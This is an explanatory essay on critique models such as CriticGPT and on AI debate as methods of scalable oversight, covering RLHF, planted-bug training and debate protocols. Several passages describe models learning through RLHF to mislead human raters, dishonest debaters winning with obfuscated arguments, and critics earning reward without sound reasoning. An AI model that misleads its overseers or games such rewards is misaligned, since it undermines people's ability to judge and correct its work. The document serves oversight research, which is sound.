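# Critique models such as CriticGPT, and why they were adopted when AI debate was not

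## What is a critique model, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A critique model is a language model that points out what is wrong with another model's answer, to help whoever has to judge that answer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced the best-known example, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code that ChatGPT writes. Its critiques go to contractors whom OpenAI pays to rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI uses those ratings to train ChatGPT, so a bug that a rater misses can do more harm than a single bad answer.

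The answerer is the model under review, and the critic is the model that reviews its answer. The judge is the person or model that gives the verdict. A rater is a person paid to score or compare answers so that developers can train on the results. A critique has to identify a specific problem, such as "this line lets users open files outside the folder", so "this code is sloppy" doesn't count. CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), takes in a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer.

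### RLHF and the errors that raters miss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way to train a model on qualities that nobody can easily write down as a formula, such as being helpful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions from human-written examples, and went on like this:

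1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Raters compare the answers and mark which ones they prefer.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences.
4. The developers train the answerer against the reward model. The answerer writes, the reward model returns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the answerer so that high-scoring kinds of answers become more likely.

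A team of 40 contractors provided the human labels. The reward model was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and the last step used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of several components of the training that now turns a raw language model into an assistant. The newest component is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic or code with tests. Human preferences matter most where no such check exists.

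The weak point is in step 4, where the answerer learns to write what raters would approve of. That usually means good answers, but if raters approve an answer containing a bug they tend to overlook, the reward model learns to give similar answers a high score. The training algorithm, which has only that score to go by, then makes such answers more common. Rejecting a good answer does less harm because it only withholds a reward rather than reinforcing a flaw, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

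OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF and predicted that it would get worse, because people would struggle to find every flaw in something like a large codebase or a scientific paper. Two years later, the CriticGPT announcement added that as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to spot.

It is less clear how much RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF, then gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long story or ten minutes to check a program. After the training, people approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs, although the models had barely become more accurate. But Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll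 examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the reward model in the story task never saw the story. The answering model saw so little of it that it could not have worked out the right choice in 86 to 88% of cases, and a model in that position can learn little besides how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the story set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the effect disappeared. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. How strong that incentive is in a well-run training process remains unknown.

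McAleese and colleagues found more direct evidence that raters miss problems. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless" and ran a version of CriticGPT on them. When it reported a problem, they asked people to check the answer again using the critique. In 24% of those cases, people found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating dropped that far only 6% of the time. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged. Still, some answers in the training data had serious flaws despite being rated "flawless".

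### Help for the judge

Researchers in the field of scalable oversight look for methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided, usually by giving them help from other AI systems.

RLHF already relies on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than writing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. Critique also relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier critic trained at OpenAI, gives the example of bugs in code. A reader looking for a bug has to consider every line and every input that might break it, but can confirm a reported bug by checking one line and one input.

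This is plausible for many bugs but false for some. A flaw may be spread across a program, so that the critic can't point to a single line. The critique may also be wrong or hard to assess. If the critic reports no flaws, the judge learns only that it found none. The usefulness of critiques depends largely on how often real errors are easy to confirm.

Researchers have proposed several other ways to help a judge, and three of them matter for understanding critique.

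Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska. Debate depends on the paper's hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A critique is like Alice's objection, except that no opponent rebuts it.

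Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent and the judge may be allowed to ask questions. In the standard version, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, the experimenters assign the consultant an answer that is right only half the time. This is a hard test because the consultant must argue for false answers as well as it can. Elasky and colleagues use a gentler version in which the consultant defends an answer it produced itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), consultancy represents the kind of supervision that RLHF provides. It did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%,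 a difference well within chance.

In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, developers first train an assistant with ordinary human feedback on a task simple enough for people to judge. That assistant helps people judge a second model on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of those jobs is easier than writing the book, and people can train the assistants by the same method. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors in the early assistants would grow from one stage to the next. A critic is one such assistant, and McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of the scheme.

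### The "/safedir" example

In OpenAI's published example of a critique, the task is to write a Python function that opens a file for a user only if the file is inside a folder named "/safedir". Websites and apps often need this check, because a user who can open any file on the machine can read things like password lists.

ChatGPT's answer converts the requested path to a full, tidied form and then tests whether that form starts with the text "/safedir". If it doesn't, the function raises an error. The tidying step makes the code look careful, since it resolves the ".." that people use to climb out of a folder. Here is how the test treats five requests:

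| Requested path | After tidying | ChatGPT's test | Should the file open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | /safedir/report.txt | passes | yes |
| /etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | fails | no |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | fails | no |
| /safedir_evil/file | /safedir_evil/file | passes | no |
| /safedir/link, a symbolic link to /etc/passwd | /safedir/link | passes | no |

A rater who tries only the first three requests will conclude that the function works. The fourth gets through because "/safedir_evil" begins with "/safedir", and the test compares the text without checking where the folder's name ends.

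In a comment on the line with the test, CriticGPT flagged the check as insecure and noted that users could get around it with symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) or similarly named directories. The comment doesn't include an example path such as "/safedir_evil/file", but a rater who reads it can think of one and see within seconds that the test lets it through. By comparison, when OpenAI asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review answers and write their own critiques, they took about fifty minutes per answer.

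The critic's comment correctly identifies both weaknesses, but its recommended fix solves only one. The fix is a Python function that compares paths folder by folder, which closes the gap in the fourth row. The comment suggests applying it to the same tidied paths, which leaves the gap in the fifth row because the tidying step does not follow symbolic links. This doesn't matter to a rater who only has to score ChatGPT's answer, but it could leave a programmer who pastes in the fix with code that still has the second weakness.

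The bug is well known. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* describes it for Java programmers and gives the standard fix, which is to end the folder's name with a slash before comparing. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) reports the same kind of flaw in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to files and tools. That flaw was fixed in July 2025.

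OpenAI took the task from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a study in which 47 people attempted security-related programming problems, 33 of them with an AI assistant. On this problem the assistant often produced a cruder version of the same check, typically without resolving the path first. One participant asked it to keep files outside "/safedir" closed and accepted a test of whether the path starts with "/safedir". Only 12% of those with the assistant wrote a secure answer, against 29% of those without, but each figure represents just four people, so the percentages are weak evidence. The participant's behaviour is more informative, because raters also accept or reject a model's code. The error in ChatGPT's answer was subtler than the 2022 assistant's, as one would expect from OpenAI's argument about improving models.

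### Critique spread and debate did not

Critique and debate come from the same research, and partly from the same people. Paul Christiano co-wrote the debate proposal and later the InstructGPT paper. Jan Leike led the work on recursive reward modelling at DeepMind, then moved to OpenAI and co-wrote both the 2022 critique paper and the CriticGPT paper. OpenAI's 2022 plan lists recursive reward modelling, debate and a related idea, iterated amplification, as techniques the company wanted to use. The debate proposal also mentions a system that gives answers and points out flaws in them, as a step towards full debate.

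Yet critique came into wide use, while researchers are still testing debate in experiments in 2026. This is odder because McAleese and colleagues concede in the CriticGPT paper that a single round of critique may be substantially weaker than debate or consultancy. If so, developers adopted the weaker method. Either they had good reasons, such as cost or convenience, or the rest of the debate adds less than its inventors hoped.

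Any answer also depends on what "in use" means. A critic may advise raters whose verdicts train a model. CriticGPT was built for this purpose, though in 2024 OpenAI announced only that it was "beginning the work to integrate" such models. A critic may also review code changes that software developers propose, and the developers can ignore its comments. Or it may serve as an automated grader, scoring answers during training with no person involved. Success in one of these roles is poor evidence about the others, because they differ in who reads the critique and what happens when it is wrong.

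## How much of debate is a critique?

A critique resembles a single move in a debate. In the full game, two AIs answer a question and then take turns arguing before a human judge. Irving and colleagues limited the number of statements and allowed both AIs to give the same answer. Each AI tries to maximize its chance of winning, and because the game is zero-sum, it can win only if the other loses.

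The judge also needs an instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." All of this happens during training, and afterwards people can ask the model for an answer without a debate. Even during training, a reward model trained on a sample of human verdicts can judge most of the debates.

Each AI in a debate can choose whichever answer it expects to defend successfully, unlike a lawyer, who has to argue for the client. The central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it holds, an AI that picks a false answer should expect its opponent to expose it, and the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues hoped to reach that point through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against a copy of itself, as Go programs do. They thought the claim might hold for some questions and judges and fail for others,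 and that it had to be tested empirically.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a toy experiment with handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, received only the six pixels they took turns revealing. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate. A critic reviewing a finished program has the same advantage as the honest player when the liar had to commit, because the program is already fixed. Unlike debaters using words, though, the players could not make up evidence, because they could only reveal pixels from the image.

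### The complexity ladder

Irving and colleagues also asked how much a weak judge could learn from a debate in principle. They used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. They put no limit on the AIs' computing power.

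In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

| Statements by the AIs | Formula | Class | The answer to q is "yes" if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P | the judge works out alone that it is |
| one | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | some x convinces the judge |
| two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | some x convinces the judge whatever y the opponent replies |
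| three | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P, the third level | some x has a convincing defence z against every objection y |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | the first AI can win whatever the second one does |

P contains the problems that the judge can solve unaided. In machine learning, this corresponds to a person showing a model what to do. NP contains problems whose solutions the judge can check but might not be able to find, like a hard sudoku. Training on human ratings corresponds to NP, since raters judge answers that they could not have written.

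At the second level, checking the solution is too hard for the judge. An example is the question of whether any program under a page long gives the right output for every input of up to 100 characters. One AI can propose a program, but the judge can't try all the inputs. An opponent can name an input on which the program fails, if one exists, and the judge then has to run the program only once to check.

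PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns and counting the primes below some enormous number. To debate the prime count, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests. For a number 300 binary digits long, this takes about 300 rounds, while checking every number below it would be infeasible.

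The judge is no more capable in the last row of the table than in the first, so all the extra power comes from the AIs and the order in which they speak.

These results are only analogies, as Irving and colleagues say. The proof requires debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who applies H without error. Nobody expects language models to solve every problem in PSPACE. Human raters are not polynomial-time programs and may, for instance, cling to a false statement they already believed. Irving and colleagues think debate works above some threshold of judging skill, but leave open whether people are above it. Complexity theorists have not proved that the levels differ, although most believe they do.

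Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, point out that debate also assumes one of the two AIs is truthful. In their alternative, the judge questions a single untrusted AI and can restore it to an earlier saved state, so its reply to one question cannot depend on the other questions. This works only for computations whose result stays correct even if a small share of the AI's answers are wrong.

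### Critique on the second level

Saunders and colleagues used the ladder to sort training methods by what people have to do. Imitating human answers is at level 0 and RLHF is at level 1. Two-step debate and two-step recursive reward modelling are both at level 2. Two-step debate, the shortest possible debate, consists of an answer, one argument against it and a verdict. In two-step recursive reward modelling, people judge answers with the help of a critic trained on human feedback.

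Both are at level 2 because a good answer, in this scheme, is one to which no valid critique exists (∃x ∀y, where x is the answer and y is the critique). People only have to recognise real flaws, not find them. At level 3, developers would train a model to critique critiques, and people would judge its output. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) mention that something similar already exists in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, where one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique. They call this "debate-like".

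The two methods share a level but differ in how easy they are to use. In Saunders and colleagues' simple version of two-step debate, the person judges only the critique, and the answer fails if the critique is helpful. In recursive reward modelling, the person judges the answer and can ignore a bad critique.

Saunders and colleagues tested the training signal that two-step debate would rely on. They took pairs of summaries, one honest and one written to mislead, and had their largest model critique both and score how helpful each critique was. The best critique's score counted against the summary. This method picked out the honest summary less reliably than having the model estimate whether each summary had flaws. Generating more critiques helped, but the gap looked unlikely to close. The helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks over serious errors, and the models date from 2022, so the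 result is a weak guide to what current models could do. It does suggest why recursive reward modelling might be easier to start with. A person who sees several critiques can benefit from one good one, even if the system can't identify it.

A real critic only approximates level 2. The symbol ∀y covers every possible critique, so the theory requires a critic that finds a valid objection whenever one exists. Real critics write a handful of comments and miss some bugs, so how close they come to level 2 depends on how often they find the flaw.

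### What CriticGPT leaves out

One difference between CriticGPT and even two-step debate is the reward. A critic in a debate is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer, whereas McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors rate highly. They told the contractors to favour critiques that are accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. The difference matters most when the answer is nearly flawless. A debating critic would then have a strong incentive to exaggerate a trivial problem, since it loses if the judge accepts the answer. CriticGPT should get a higher rating if it doesn't exaggerate, as long as the contractor would notice the exaggeration.

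Debate also trains the answerer. Both sides learn from the same game, so a better critic forces the answerer to write answers that withstand criticism, and better answers force the critic to search harder for flaws. McAleese and colleagues trained only the critic. It critiqued ChatGPT's answers, but ChatGPT did not learn from the critiques. OpenAI could later train ChatGPT on ratings that people made with CriticGPT's help, which would complete the two steps of recursive reward modelling. The CriticGPT paper leaves out that experiment because of its cost. It assumes that ratings which catch more bugs will produce a better model, but acknowledges that critics might also introduce their own biases.

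The answerer cannot reply to the critique in either CriticGPT's setup or a two-step debate, where the verdict comes right after the attack. But debate training penalises the answerer for answers that invite a successful attack, so it has a reason to include a defence in its answer, such as a comment explaining why a line of code is safe. CriticGPT's answerer gets no such training.

CriticGPT is still adversarial in the narrower sense that it looks for faults in another model's work. Its training also included a kind of contest, in which contractors hid bugs in ChatGPT's code and checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The critic's opponents were these contractors, and no model defended its own code.

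### A missing input check

A reply can matter even when the critique is accurate. Suppose a model writes the order page for an online shop. The function `handle_order` reads the customer's form, then calls `unit_price`, which divides the total by the number of items. The critic quotes the line with the division and comments that nothing checks the number first, so an order for zero items would crash the page.

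The critique is specific, so a rater can confirm within seconds that `unit_price` contains no check. The rater then marks the answer down.

If the answerer then gets a turn, it can point to a line in `handle_order` that rejects any order for fewer than one item before `unit_price` runs. The rater can confirm this just as quickly, and reverses the verdict because no customer can trigger the crash. Without the answerer's help, the rater could have found that line only by reading the rest of the program, which the critique was supposed to make unnecessary.

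The reply is the z in the formula for the ladder's third level. With two steps, the judge has to see through a misleading objection without help, but a third step means the judge only has to check the defence.

The critic might be able to answer this too. If the shop's monthly sales report also calls `unit_price` without checking for zero, the bug is real after all, and a judge who stopped after the answerer's reply would wrongly dismiss it. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate run until one side resigns because it thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels certain. The debate has failed if the verdict keeps changing up to the last statement, which researchers can detect by asking for the judge's opinion after each turn. Experiments are needed to measure how much replies help real judges.

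*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer exchange over a large code change. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes one step that calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. Finally, the reviewer objects that the documentation describes a different version from the one the company runs. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

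### Obfuscated arguments

That exchange works because each debater knows which part of the other's argument to attack. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds an argument that both debaters know contains an error, but neither can locate it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a debater can win with a false claim. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test tells both debaters that the claim is false, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges that are about equally likely to contain one, and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number. That is infeasible, and the security of RSA encryption depends on it being so. He can only guess a range, which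 Alice then splits into ten more. The debate will probably end on a small range that does contain no factor, and Alice will win.

More rounds make this worse, since Bob has to guess right every time. The PSPACE result doesn't help him, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and such a debater would factor the number.

The problem also arose outside number theory, in experiments that the researcher Beth Barnes ran with human debaters. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes a solution to it among the conditions for relying on debate. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives an example closer to code review, in which a change puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and most likely the programmer who wrote it can't either.

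A critic that has to quote a specific line is in the same position as Bob, because it may have good reason to distrust the code but no specific line to quote.

One solution is to stop splitting the argument up. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) presented protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For software, this would mean documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance.

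### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the splitting but no longer ask Bob to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes a claim, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely he thinks it is to be true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
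3. If Bob's new probabilities don't fit his previous one, Alice gains or loses points depending on whether she called the direction of the error correctly.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities. The stakes rise each round, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

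In the prime-number example, Bob can now say that the whole claim is almost certainly false and give each of the ten ranges a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor. To gain, Alice has to find a range where his probability is off in a direction she can predict, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range without a factor, Bob was off by only a tenth, and after another such split he will be off by a hundredth, so her false claim gains her almost nothing. Similarly, someone reviewing the giant Python function could give low odds that it works, and the coder would need good tests to show otherwise.

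This protects the judge from false arguments, but it also lets Bob defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about each of many steps. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. To overturn it, a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fall, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to make the whole proof fail.

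Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. An honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer the subclaims itself. An honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation, whether or not the argument is stable. "Comparable" overstates the case, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the researchers keep that number small. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the way an earlier version defined stability.

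In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes admired the proof but said the protocol does not solve her original examples. She thinks the hard part was always accepting long honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look just like them. A judge who rejects both is safe but learns nothing. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth. They left open how often that happens and whether a judge can tell that the evidence is independent.

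Li and colleagues have since simplified the game. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks a part to examine. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob can object. If she says that two thirds support her when the majority is really against her, at least a quarter of the papers she counts on must fail, so Bob can catch her a quarter of the time by picking one at random. With three levels of such claims, he catches her about once in 64 debates, so the number of debates needed is a modest multiple of 64. Checking everything would mean looking at 99³ items, or about 970,000. Honesty is now the best strategy on every question and against any opponent, whereas the older protocol guaranteed this only on average and under weaker conditions.

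But the new game handles only the same stable arguments as the old one. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that outputs yes or no.

Little is known about how well any of this works with real models. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts. The models settled into useless strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can learn. That may be right, but they used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training, so the failure is weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

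## How was CriticGPT trained?

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with much the same RLHF method used for ChatGPT, except that contractors compared critiques instead of answers. The researchers added a step called tampering, in which contractors planted bugs in most of the answers before anyone wrote a critique. They also added a search procedure that generates several critiques and selects one when the finished critic is in use.

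Saunders and colleagues collected critiques that people had written and trained OpenAI's earlier critic to imitate them, which limits a critic to what those people could find. With RLHF, contractors only have to recognise the better of several critiques, so the critic can learn to report bugs they would have missed. This works only if they can tell a good critique from a bad one, which is hard. Tampering was meant to make this easier.

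### The answers

McAleese and colleagues took the critic's inputs, pairs of questions and answers, from the data OpenAI collects for training ChatGPT. They kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, then extracted the largest block of code from each and discarded the surrounding explanation.

The programs were short, with tampered answers averaging about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 95% of them under about 660. OpenAI listed this as a limitation, because models that work on their own produce far longer output. The training data contained no multi-file projects.

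Data collection ran for several months. The total and average lengths in the paper imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 untouched ones. By this count, tampering supplied about 56% of the training data, though McAleese and colleagues say it supplied "the large majority".

### Planting the bugs

Contractors inserted one or more subtle bugs into an answer written by a model, then explained each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. For example, ChatGPT might have written a function that returns all orders placed up to and including a given date. A contractor could change "<=" to "<" and then comment that the function leaves out orders placed on that date. The program would still run, and a reader could easily miss the change.

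The contractors also had to check that a critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. This was a low bar, because a critic that catches a bug 80% of the time will still miss it at least once in three tries about 49% of the time, if its attempts are independent. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. They updated the contractors' critic twice during the process, so many of the bugs were meant to fool ordinary ChatGPT and many others an early CriticGPT.

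The idea came from work on evaluation. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk given sixteen months before OpenAI announced CriticGPT, credited it to William Saunders. Researchers testing whether an assistant helps people judge answers need real tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone but have a known verdict, and such tasks are rare. Saunders's solution was to take a real answer and make it worse on purpose, so that researchers know what is wrong with it. In a similar test in 2022, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a hidden flaw, along with the critique a good reviewer should produce, and checked whether other people found the flaw. McAleese and colleagues turned this kind of test into their main source of training data.

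Someone in Leike's audience objected that a judge might learn to spot the traces of an edit without understanding what was wrong with the answer. Leike agreed that this could happen and said its practical importance was an open question. McAleese and colleagues later tested for it by training classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small classifiers struggled, and accuracy rose smoothly with size, so the edits probably left no easily detected traces. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, which suggests that they were not relying on the same cues.

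### Why a known bug makes critiques easier to grade

Without planted bugs, contractors have trouble rating critiques for much the same reason people need CriticGPT, which is that errors in code can be hard to spot. If a critique says that the code misuses a library's time-zone function, a contractor who has never used the library can't easily tell whether this is true. If the critique overlooks a serious bug, the contractor will probably overlook it too, and may prefer whichever critique is better written. Many ordinary answers also contain no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them provides little useful training data.

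Hiring better programmers may not fix this. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a review comment on someone else's code was correct. Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT and then on OpenAI's later code reviewer, also described rejecting the reviewer's comments on familiar code and finding, after an hour of investigation, that they were right.

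McAleese and colleagues had the same contractor plant the bug and then compare the critiques, because that person knew what to look for. When different contractors judged the same critiques, they agreed more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about its other qualities. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, particularly for low-rated code taken straight from ChatGPT's training data, but agreed much more on answers that had a planted bug and a description of it.

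Tampered ChatGPT answers suited the critic's training better than an existing collection of bugs. Both provide known flaws, but a tampered answer is still mostly ChatGPT's work, and the critic's job is to review code written by ChatGPT.

To test the effect of tampering, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of untouched code. These critics did far worse on both natural and planted bugs. The researchers suspect that contractors' disagreements produced a poor reward model, which led to a poor critic. The agreement figures fit that explanation, but the evidence for this finding is weaker than for the main results because GPT-4 did the grading, imitating the human evaluation, and no humans evaluated these critics. The researchers also limit the finding to their own compute budget. If they dropped the tampered comparisons without replacing them, some of the drop in performance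 may have come from having less data.

Tampering also solves only part of the grading problem. The contractor can check whether a critique found the planted bug, but has no reference for judging its other comments. A convincing but false claim about an unfamiliar library is as hard to dismiss in a tampered answer as in any other.

### Planted bugs and natural ones

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on planted bugs that they had kept out of training and on natural mistakes by ChatGPT. The natural mistakes came from answers that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. OpenAI most wanted to find natural bugs that raters miss, but neither set contains these, because people had invented the planted bugs and had already caught all the natural ones.

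Because it was trained mostly on planted bugs, the critic learned not to mention many types of error that contractors seldom planted. McAleese and colleagues listed the difference between planted and natural bugs as one of the main limitations of their work. They suggested that models could be trained to plant the bugs, since their bugs might look more like a model's own mistakes.

Other researchers have since used models to plant bugs, though to train models that repair code rather than critique it. A plainly worded request is not enough. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), it led to superficial one-line bugs. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), Choi, Kaya and colleagues trained one model both to plant bugs and to fix them, and rewarded it for planting bugs that it could fix on some attempts but not all. The bugs became harder,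 as intended, but less realistic, and the model's ability to fix bugs made by people improved at first and then declined. When the researchers added a reference set of 900 bugs made by people and by models, and rewarded the model for planting bugs that resembled them, the average share of bugs fixed rose from 29.1% to 36.1%.

Choi and colleagues also measured how much the source of a bug matters. For one set of programs, annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution, much as OpenAI's contractors did to ChatGPT's answers. GPT-5.2 repaired 68% of these programs without seeing any test results. On the same tasks, it repaired only 17 to 20% of the faulty programs that two other language models had written while trying to solve them. Undoing a small edit is much easier than rewriting a program that took the wrong approach from the start. A critic only has to point out the error,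 so the gap is probably smaller for critics. Still, a model trained on planted bugs could look much better than it is.

Accidental bugs may be better training data than deliberate ones. *BugPilot* (2025) compared bugs a model inserted on purpose with bugs a model introduced unintentionally during ordinary development work. Repair models trained on the accidental bugs did 2% better with half as many examples.

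### Ratings, reward model and PPO

After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered answer. Models had written three, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the known bug | definitely missed it | definitely included it |
| Comprehensive | missed clear and severe problems | mentioned all of them |
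| Contains a nitpick | no | yes |
| Contains a false alarm | no | yes |
| Concise | very wordy | very concise |
| Overall quality | worst of the group | best of the group |

If the answer contained several planted bugs, the contractor gave a separate rating for each. Contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced colleagues reviewed a random sample of their tasks (14% for the median contractor). Independent raters rated the contractors' critiques lower than the contractors themselves did, but contractors occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful or more comprehensive than their own.

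The reward model learned to predict only the ranking by overall quality. The other ratings mainly served to measure progress. A false alarm therefore lowered a critique's reward only if contractors noticed it and gave the whole critique a lower overall rating.

McAleese and colleagues started the reward model and the critic from the same partly trained model as ChatGPT. They trained the reward model on all their critique comparisons, plus as much of ChatGPT's comparison data as their computing resources allowed. They then trained the critic with proximal policy optimisation, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely while limiting how much each update can change the model. During this stage, the critic received only requests for critiques. The critic got less training than ChatGPT did, which matters when comparing the two.

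Some later critics learn from rewards that a program can compute instead of from human ratings. *DeepCritic* (2025) trained a critic of mathematical solutions with a reward of 1 if its final verdict was correct and 0 otherwise. This reward is inexpensive and objective, but a critic can earn it with a correct verdict and a bad explanation.

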